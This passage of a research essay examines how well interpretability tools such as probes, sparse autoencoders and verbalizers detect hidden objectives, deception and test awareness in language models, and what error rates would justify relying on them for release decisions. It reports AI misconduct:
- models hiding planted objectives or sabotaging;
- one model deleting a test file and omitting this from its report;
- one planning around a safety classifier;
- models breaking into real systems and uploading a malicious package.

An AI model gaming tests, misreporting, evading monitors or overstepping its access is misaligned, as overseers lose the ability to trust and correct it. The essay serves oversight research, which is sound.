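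The set-up of the investigation needs to be fixed in advance for the same reason. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors extra material before the auditors tested a model for cheating on programming tasks. When the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, the average cheating score in one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. When the auditor had transcripts from a related benchmark, the score in another comparison rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and most of that increase remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract. Somebody who chose the material after seeing such results could make the same model look honest or dishonest.

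Auditing games need new behaviours because auditors learn about old ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because it had not learned about the Marks game. Later models may well have been trained on text about it, and the same will be true of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. New behaviours should also come from several kinds of training, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the type of training can change a tool's score drastically.

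Finally, developers should freeze a tool before the test begins. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models and then included those models in the results. All 12 had learned discretion by imitation, and models of that kind were the only ones on which white-box tools did not lower the average. The adjustment can't fully explain that difference, because half of the 12 belonged to the class that learned from demonstrations, where the tools made little difference. But the model that opposed AI regulation, which provided the strongest evidence for SAEs, was one of the 12.

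Freezing a tool includes deciding when to stop training it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders on several auditing tasks, such as catching a detail that a model had made up without saying so. Performance improved on every task early in training but later declined on some. A developer who picked the best version after seeing the scores would overstate how well the tool works on a new model.

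The three most recent games meet different parts of this standard:

| | AuditBench | Natural language autoencoder game | Sabotage game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | Yes, including strong tools | Conversation with the target | The audit was itself black-box |
| Clean models | None | None | Two of five |
| Scoring | One automated judge, with ten guesses allowed | Adjusted on 22 reports, then frozen | A stated probability for each model |
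| Fresh behaviours | 8 of 14 played no part in tuning | No, but the auditor did not know of the earlier game | Yes, though the auditor knew the general type |
| Frozen tools | Tuned on 12 models that also counted | Layer chosen with help from earlier research | Yes, with the settings of a real audit |

The Marks game had a single affected target, so it could not measure false alarms either. The sandbagging game included clean models and a blinded blue team, but only ten models and one team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* states that this is too few to estimate a detection rate. The sabotage game has the same weakness, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still pass two out of two clean models a quarter of the time.

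No game in the table combines an interpretability tool, a strong black-box baseline and clean models. There is therefore some evidence that white-box tools can help an auditor describe a problem that is known to exist, but very little about how often the tools would flag a model that has no problem.

### Weak investigators

Defenders of white-box tools can argue that AuditBench used too weak an investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model when the benchmark appeared, and laboratories now have far more capable ones. A better investigator might have recognised the clue about programming formats. In the invented example above, raising u from 50% to 90% would lift the success rate from 38% to 62% with no change to the tool. The sabotage game also supports this argument, since Bowman caught two saboteurs that the automated agent's report had missed. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the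 gap may narrow as agents improve.

But a stronger investigator would also do better without the tool. If its success rate with chat alone rose from 35% to 60%, and adding the tool brought it to 62%, the tool's gain would be only 2 points, smaller than before. Haiku was also strong enough to benefit from at least one tool, since text completion with a helper raised its success rate by 22.5 points. That tool returns ordinary text, which is easier to use than a list of features. This suggests that some white-box tools need better presentation as much as they need a stronger investigator.

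Karvonen and colleagues tested much stronger investigators on a different task, which was to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a behaviour that nobody had planted. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs did not improve the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool did not help either. A capable investigator is therefore not always enough for these tools to help, although the result does not show how Opus 4.8 would perform on AuditBench.

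A game can test the objection by using a weak and a strong investigator, each with and without the tool. If the gain grows with the investigator's ability, the defenders are right. It also helps to show the tool's outputs to a reader who already knows the planted behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did during development. This reader will see hints that nobody else would, so the result is roughly an upper limit on what an investigator could learn from the outputs. If even this reader finds nothing, a better investigator won't either.

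For a release decision, it matters whether the tool helps the investigator the laboratory will actually use. Treutlein and colleagues used the settings of a real audit and the person who normally conducts it, and the laboratory with the clean result could do the same. It could mix several affected and several clean models with its release candidate, have the interpretability team examine all of them under the usual deadline, and count how many of the affected models also receive the finding "No sign of a hidden objective."

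## Evidence from models with nothing planted in them

In such a game, somebody would still have deliberately trained every affected model to misbehave. Results from ordinary models are more relevant, because the laboratory's release candidate is an ordinary model and the results don't depend on whether a planted behaviour resembles a real one. But these results are also the hardest to score, because there are no known correct answers to check them against.

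This matters more for some properties than others. An expert can tell from a user's request whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, but it is much harder to tell from a model's reply whether the model meant to deceive someone.

### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

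Cybersecurity experts labelled short attack requests and harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The team added ordinary user traffic, synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and very long prompts that place a short request among whole code repositories. This gave a separate error rate for each kind of prompt. The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe the team selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

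| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
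| Misses: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: attacks disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe performed acceptably on short attack prompts but missed almost every long one. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 9, each harmless token scores −1, and any result above 0 raises an alarm. On its own, the attack averages 9. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe raises no alarm. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which would still be 9.

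Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more text that could trigger one. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A laboratory that tests a probe on short statements and then runs it on hours of agent work could run into either problem.

The error rates also depend on where the team set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare. They suspect some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels, but an expert can correct these by rereading the disputed prompts, without knowing anything about the model. It also doesn't matter much whether the probe detects malice or only the vocabulary that goes with it, as long as the error rates stay about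 as low on real traffic.

### Deception probes and their labels

The best-known deception probes have error rates that look even better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published them in February 2025. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with simple examples, such as replies the model gave when told to be honest or to be deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, one probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The team still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

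In later tests, two of these probes raised false alarms on honest text, as described above, and von Klinski and colleagues found faults in all eight published probes they tested.

A more basic question is what was counted to get the 95% to 99%. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Applying that label requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

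In the insider-trading test, the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. An employee passes on a tip, the model trades on it against company policy, and the boss then asks whether the model had inside information. If the model denies it, the transcript counts as deceptive. But the model may be playing a character in a story, without trying to mislead the person who wrote the prompt.

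Smith and colleagues found some evidence of role-play in a different benchmark, MASK, which uses invented situations to measure how often models lie. In one situation, the model is a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely have written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that asking this draws attention to how artificial the prompts are, so the model may not have been treating them as fiction beforehand.

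Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie, although the model may be reporting its belief honestly.

A behaviour that reliably misleads people may involve no plan to mislead them. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor,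 or it might only have acquired a habit. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary what the monitor could detect and see whether the model adapted.

Wrong labels can distort a tool's measured error rate enough to make a worse tool score higher. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 60 are strategic deception and 40 are role-play. A detector that responds only to strategic deception would catch all 60 but have a measured miss rate of 40%. A detector that responds to any false statement would catch all 100 and have a measured miss rate of zero, even though it would also flag short stories that users had asked for.

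Researchers can partly get around the problem in several ways. They can label a transcript deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states the intention. These labels are fairly safe, but a probe that detects only the written statement will score as well as one that detects deception, and any deception the reasoning doesn't state will be labelled honest. Looking for lies instead of deception means researchers don't have to establish what the model intended, but they still have to establish what it believed. Agents doing real work provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. But Smith and colleagues warn that these cases are often just as hard to label, since there are more possible explanations for what the agent did.

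Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic deception. They accept that it might, and a defender of these probes could point out that steering directions from a single pair of prompts sometimes work broadly. But a laboratory would want such a test before it paused a deployment because of an alarm, and would need one even more before it relied on the absence of an alarm.

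### Internal readings in system cards

Developers have to make decisions without perfect labels, so they look for other evidence that a reading is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such readings at unusual length. They came from SAE features, directions and an activation verbalizer, and some have much more support than others.

| Reading | Support from outside the reading |
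|---|---|
| Directions for calm emotions promote destructive actions | Steering changed how often they happened, and ordinary transcripts showed the same pattern |
| An "unsafe and risky code" feature is active while the model hunts for credentials | Steering affected the hunt, but not in a simple way |
| The model is hiding that it saw the answer to its task | Its written reasoning says so |
| The model is trying to fool a grader | It wrote a false statement into its code, but nobody tested whether the internal state caused this |

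The first of these has the best support. Anthropic's researchers took transcripts in which the model had done something hard to undo, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. They cut each transcript off just before the action and steered the model with various directions as it continued. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, the calm directions were also more active just before destructive actions. Anthropic had not expected emotion to have this effect, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation. However, the researchers tried many directions and used an earlier version of the model in which the problem was worse.

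The credential case shows that steering a feature in only one direction can mislead. The model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched another program's memory for them. Suppressing the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model stop considering this and work by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Suppression alone would suggest that the feature drives the misbehaviour, while amplification alone would suggest that it prevents it. An alarm based on this feature could therefore go off when the model was about to misbehave or when it was about to refuse.

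Anthropic found many of its examples by searching training transcripts automatically. The system flagged a transcript if a chosen feature, such as one for deception, was more active than in about 99% of a comparison set. A version of Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the team dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of what remained. This is a sensible way to find leads, and it uncovered training problems that Anthropic sometimes fixed. But the published examples are only the ones that passed this selection. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require counting the discarded transcripts too, and estimating a miss rate would require reading a sample of the transcripts that the system never flagged.

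The tools sometimes disagreed. In one episode the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test file. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. Anthropic may be right, but the prompt had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the verbalizer could have inferred a grader from the prompt alone. The disagreement should count against the verbalizer's reading if agreement would have counted in its favour.

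In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. "Aware" could mean that the model represents these actions as breaking a rule, or that it represents them as wrong.

In one case, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round the block. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention rather than a judgement that it was wrong. To show that Mythos 5 judges its own violations to be wrong, someone would need to find cases in which the model breaks a rule it treats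 as mistaken, and check that the interpretability reading changes.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The internal readings most relevant to a release are those about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports using natural language autoencoders to find signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive coding, where the model's output never expressed any suspicion, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

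These percentages depend on how the team counted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader check the description of each one. A single description that referred to a test was enough to count the whole transcript. If a share p of descriptions does so, independently of one another, the share of transcripts counted is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

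A p of only 0.6% gives 26%. With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same model would score 70%. Real descriptions are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why 26% doesn't measure the strength of the model's suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their measure is not calibrated and recommend using it only for comparisons.

The measure works fairly well for comparisons. To set the noise level, the team applied it to 50 ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The team also steered the model with a direction taken from prompts that announce a test. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction increased references to testing in the descriptions,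 and subtracting it reduced them.

This shows that the verbalizer responds to something in the activations, but it does not establish whether that something is a suspicion, as Šekrst and Geld objected. Their objection applies especially to SWE-bench, because its problems come from public projects and some descriptions mention the benchmark by name. A model can recognise the benchmark without concluding that anyone is checking its honesty.

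For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the verbalizer to read the activation at the start of each model turn in its automated behavioural tests. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real internal coding work, only seven showed unspoken awareness. A separate probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both tools flagged all four of the system card's detailed examples, so these examples look more convincing than a random flagged turn would.

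An early version of Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved moderately more often when Anthropic suppressed three directions associated with being tested. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating more often with people trying to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Random directions had smaller effects. So the tests probably made this model look somewhat safer than it was. The experiment does not show that 7.6% is the right figure, because it changed the directions and did not check the verbalizer's descriptions one by one.

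### The training data behind replies in the wrong language

Researchers interpreted nearly all of this evidence after seeing what the model did, when a plausible explanation is easy to find. To guard against this, they can run a prospective test, in which they record a prediction based on a tool's reading before they know the outcome, then check it.

The closest available example is the case mentioned earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne". They examined five such transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and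 Spanish. In each, the descriptions persistently referred to the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. The team guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for faint signs of what language the user "really" spoke. The team later found training data that matched this guess.

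The training data exists independently of the verbalizer, and the search could have found nothing, so this is better evidence than agreement between two internal tools. In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a tracing method based on SAE features supported this. This prediction could also have failed, but there was no outside record to check it against.

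The published account of the language case leaves out how many other guesses the descriptions prompted that led nowhere. It is also unclear how much the tool contributed, since an engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have searched for mismatched languages anyway. Finding the faulty examples does not prove that they caused the behaviour. Training a copy of the model without them would test that.

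A laboratory could close most of these gaps with little effort. Before searching, the interpretability team would write down what it expects to find and roughly how much of it. A colleague who has the transcripts but no readings from inside the model would do the same. If they did this for every unexplained behaviour over six months, the laboratory would have a record of successes and failures for the team and for the colleague, and comparing the two records would show what the tool adds.

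The closest thing to such a record so far is the study by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, in which verbalizers and SAEs did not help strong investigators predict the effects of changing a prompt. One good lead about training data doesn't outweigh that discouraging result, but the two tasks differ enough that both findings could hold.

### Intrusions into real systems

Sometimes an ordinary model does something seriously wrong, which creates an unplanned test case. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

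In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, but withdrew that judgement after experiments and readings of the model's internals, which let it compare the two kinds of evidence.

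Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the transcript from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the network was real. The model then acknowledged in 88% of runs that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but acted outside its permitted environment about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

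The internal readings provided much weaker evidence. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) a natural language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

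The 19% could also come from the verbalizer's own inferences about the text. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the evidence as real, so a verbalizer adapted from the same model might well do so too, even if Mythos 5 had no doubts during the incident.

Anthropic raises a similar problem with descriptions of the model as rationalising. When the researchers interrupted the transcript to ask whether any harm was being done, 103 of the 2,430 answers that denied it (4%) gave a stable signal of rationalisation. The model was writing an argument for why its situation was simulated, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text. Another incident offers a more useful comparison. An unreleased research model showed the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway, and showed no reliable signal in answers where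 it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing, so the two groups differ in text as well as motive.

The incidents show that a model can get good results before release and still be severely misaligned. Anthropic had reported in earlier system cards that its models were sometimes reckless, but its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In the later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited the incidents as the reason.

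These incidents could still become a proper test of the tools. Nobody can establish what Mythos 5 believed, but researchers know which systems were real and can measure how often the model stops when they restart it from a given point. A team could fix its tool's settings, mix excerpts from the incidents with excerpts from genuine simulations, and have investigators use the tool's readings to predict where the model would stop. Other investigators would make the same predictions from the text alone. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders can't run white-box tools on it without the model's weights, so a developer would have to run the test or give someone else access. The test would cover only misbehaviour that people noticed, so it could not show how often the tool passes a model whose misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

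## What should be known before a tool helps decide a release

The laboratory with the clean result needs to know how often its tool passes a model that has a hidden objective. It can't get that rate from evidence on ordinary models, but it can calculate how low the rate would have to be before the result should affect the release.

### From a reading to a probability

Suppose 2% of models like the release candidate have a hidden objective. This is the base rate, the risk before anyone runs the tool. Suppose also that the tool flags 80% of affected models and 5% of clean ones. All three figures are invented. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

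| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No hidden objective | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

An alarm would be right in 16 of 65 cases, or about 25%. Most alarms would be false because there are so many clean models that the 5% wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of affected models that are caught. After a clean result, the chance that a model is affected would be 4 in 935, or about 0.4%.

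The 80% detection rate would have to come from tests on planted objectives. If the tool finds only 22% of real ones, a clean result leaves a risk of about 1.6%. The team would still report "No sign of a hidden objective", but the risk would have fallen by less than a fifth. A rate like 22% is plausible, since activation oracles identified 41% of the quirks in trained model organisms overall, but only 11% in the integrated versions.

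Nobody knows the base rate either, and the answers depend heavily on it:

| Base rate | Risk after an alarm (80% detection) | Risk after a clean result (80% detection) | Risk after an alarm (22% detection) | Risk after a clean result (22% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 52% | 17% |

The base rate is hard to estimate partly because it depends on what counts as an affected model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents. If "affected" means that some scenario can bring out such behaviour, the base rate may be close to 100%, and the laboratory would learn little from an alarm. The rate could be far lower if "affected" means that the model has a lasting objective it conceals.

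A laboratory can report what a clean result is worth without settling the base rate, by giving its effect on the odds:

odds after = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With 80% detection the multiplier is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21. With 22% detection it is 0.78 / 0.95, or 0.82. A multiplier of 1 would mean the result carried no information.

### How many test cases a miss rate needs

Suppose the tool finds the planted behaviour in all 14 models tested, each with an unrelated behaviour. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)¹⁴, which is about 5% when m is 0.19. The usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore 19%, so the tool could still miss nearly one affected model in five.

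AuditBench has 56 models, and 56 independent successes would bring the bound down to about 5%. But those models share 14 behaviours, each trained into the same base model in four ways. An SAE with a good feature for AI regulation would probably help with all four models that oppose it, and an SAE without one would probably fail on all four. Statisticians correct for such overlap by calculating an effective number of tests:

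effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

N is the number of models, k is how many share each behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With N = 56 and k = 4, a correlation of 1 makes the 56 results equivalent to 14 independent tests. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 22, with an upper bound of about 13%. Only a correlation of zero gives the full 56.

Running an investigator 16 times on each model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, measures the result for that model more precisely but adds no new behaviours. Researchers also thought up the 14 behaviours themselves, but the formula treats them as a random sample of what a real model might hide.

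The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Bowman's audit in the sabotage game flagged neither of its two clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. To show a rate below 5%, a laboratory needs to test 59 clean models without a false alarm. It can produce clean models fairly cheaply by repeating the training runs it uses for its model organisms and leaving out the planted data.

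### The argument for clearing a model

A team that wants its clean result to count in favour of release relies on four premises:

1. The tool finds planted objectives at a known rate.
2. Real hidden objectives look like planted ones to the tool.
3. Training has not changed what the tool reads.
4. The people who decide give the reading the right weight.

How often a tool finds planted objectives depends on the combination of tool, investigator and settings. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the rates from AuditBench, where most white-box tools gave the investigator little help, apply to its own audits. It can measure the rate itself with its own staff and deadline, so this premise is the easiest to fix.

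The resemblance between real and planted objectives is harder to establish, and a partial resemblance isn't enough. Suppose the tool detects 80% of planted objectives, but only a fifth of real ones resemble them. On the rest it detects 7.5%, hardly more than its false-alarm rate of 5%. Overall detection is then

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 22%

which is the pessimistic figure used above. The best available response is to plant objectives in several ways and use the worst result, but even the worst result could be better than the tool's performance on a real case.

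Training can make a probe's score a less reliable measure of deception in two ways. Ordinary further training may change how the model represents deception, so that the probe's weights no longer fit. The problem is more serious if the laboratory trains the model to keep the probe's score low. The model can then lower the score either by becoming honest or by representing deception in a form the probe doesn't detect, and the training signal rewards both equally.

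#### Data scientists who trusted the charts

The premise about decision-makers has the oldest evidence against it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools for explaining simpler models. They gave 11 participants a dataset with deliberate faults, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for interpreting the model. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four participants identified this fault. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

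Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even after standard tutorials. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did so even when shown manipulated, nonsensical explanations, though the more experienced did so less often.

The study used small models of tabular data, and a bad decision would have harmed nobody, so we can't tell from it how often a release committee would make the same mistake. But a committee reading a verbalizer's output may be more likely to make it because, unlike the charts, a fluent English sentence about what a model "wants" seems to need no interpretation.

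Sanchez and Yu warn that interpretation methods can produce plausible rationalisations that persuade reviewers, and they recommend negative controls. For example, a laboratory could mix real verbalizer descriptions with descriptions taken from unrelated transcripts. If reviewers find signs of a hidden objective about as often in both sets, they are responding to the wording rather than to evidence about the model.

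### What a reading is worth to the people deciding

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and a score for how good each action would be in each state. The value of a signal, such as an explanation, is how much the best use of it raises the expected score above that of the best single action chosen without it.

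An explanation can have three kinds of value. Theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the available information. Human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people don't already achieve unaided. Behavioural value is the change that actually occurs when people receive the explanation.

Guo and colleagues show that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction gives no new information to an ideal reasoner who has the same data. Similarly, in a release decision, a reading computed from the model's weights and transcripts adds no information to them. Its value comes entirely from helping people who can't work through billions of numbers themselves, so a laboratory has to measure what those people do with it. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

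The laboratory's choice fits this framework. Let the cost of a delay be 1, and assume that the delay is long enough to find and remove an objective if there is one. Let the cost of releasing an affected model be L. A delay is then worthwhile when the probability of a hidden objective exceeds 1/L. With the invented error rates and a base rate of 2%, the expected costs are:

| | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
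| Risk above which a delay is worthwhile | 5% | 1% |
| Best decision without the tool | Release | Delay |
| Expected cost without the tool | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Expected cost with 80% detection | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Expected cost with 22% detection | 0.37 | 1.00 |

When L is 20, the laboratory would release the model without the tool, so only an alarm can change the decision. Even the version with 22% detection helps slightly. When L is 100, the laboratory would delay without the tool, so only a clean result can change the decision. The version with 22% detection doesn't help here, because its clean result leaves a risk of 1.6%, which is still above the 1% limit for release.

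A laboratory that knows how weak the weaker tool is gains nothing from it, but one that trusts it too much can do worse than if it had ignored the tool. A committee that believed the 80% figure and released the model after a clean result would have an expected loss of 1.61, compared with 1.00 for ignoring the tool.

A laboratory could run mock release meetings to measure how an interpretability team's findings affect decisions. Each group would consider a model that the organisers know to be flawed or sound, and a random half of the groups would see the team's finding along with the other evidence. If those groups release more flawed models than the others do, the laboratory should keep such findings out of real meetings until it presents them better.

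### Evidence for a lead, an alarm and a clearance

A tool's leads have to be right often enough to save more time than they take to check. If checking a lead takes one day and a correct lead saves 20 days, the tool is worth using when more than 5% of its leads are right. The laboratory needs a way to check leads without the tool, such as searching the training data, but it doesn't need to know the tool's miss rate.

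An alarm justifies a delay when the risk given the alarm exceeds 1/L. If L is 20 and the detection rate is 80%, an alarm justifies a delay as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 31%. If the detection rate is 22%, that limit falls to about 8.5%. An alarm that is probably false can therefore still justify a delay of a few weeks. Abandoning the model is a much larger loss and needs stronger evidence, so an alarm should normally start an investigation rather than decide the release.

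If a second test with the same error rates also sounded an alarm, the 25% would rise to about 84%, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. An SAE and a verbalizer that both react to staged-looking prompts would not make independent mistakes. Second tests also discard real cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog review of the company's latest risk assessment, thezvi reports that the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

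A clearance requires the risk after a clean result to fall below 1/L. With the invented base rate and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this sets a limit on the miss rate:

| Cost of releasing an affected model, in delays | Highest tolerable miss rate | Independent, realistic cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 5 |
| 200 | 23% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 63 |

Fourteen straight successes, which put an upper bound of 19% on the miss rate, would be enough if the harm from a bad release is no worse than about 240 delays. If the harm is as bad as 1,000 delays, the laboratory would need to test 63 behaviours without a miss, more than four times as many as AuditBench contains. A single miss would raise that number to about 100. The requirement that the behaviours be realistic is harder to meet than any of these numbers, since 63 narrow, easily detected model organisms would not qualify.

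Some of the resulting requirements come from published work, and others follow only from the arithmetic:

| What should be known | Lead | Alarm | Clearance | Origin of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code reads the right activations from the version due for release | Yes | Yes | Yes | FDA guidance on medical software, by analogy |
| Someone can confirm the finding without the tool | Yes | Before a final decision | Impossible for a clean result | Sanchez and Yu's top tier |
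| False-alarm rate on clean models | Roughly | Yes | Roughly | Calculation |
| Upper bound on the miss rate in realistic cases | No | No | Yes | Calculation |
| Results from several planting methods | No | Helpful | Yes | Szablewski and colleagues' experiments |
| Gain over black-box methods | Helpful | Yes | Yes | Guo and colleagues' definition of value |
| Effect on the people who decide | No | Yes | Yes | Guo and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues |

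The numerical thresholds depend on the costs and base rates, but regardless of these values, a laboratory that has measured only its tool's false-alarm rate has not validated the tool for clearing a model for release.

### When validation expires

The FDA requires medical software to be validated again after any change. Following that rule literally would take a lot of testing, because a laboratory constantly produces new checkpoints. The amount of new testing can instead depend on what has changed.

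Even if a later checkpoint from the same training run seems similar, the laboratory should repeat the software checks and rerun the tool on a few organisms built from the new checkpoint. If detection has dropped noticeably, it should repeat the test with the full set. According to thezvi, Anthropic has acknowledged that the evidence in its reviews before internal deployment comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.

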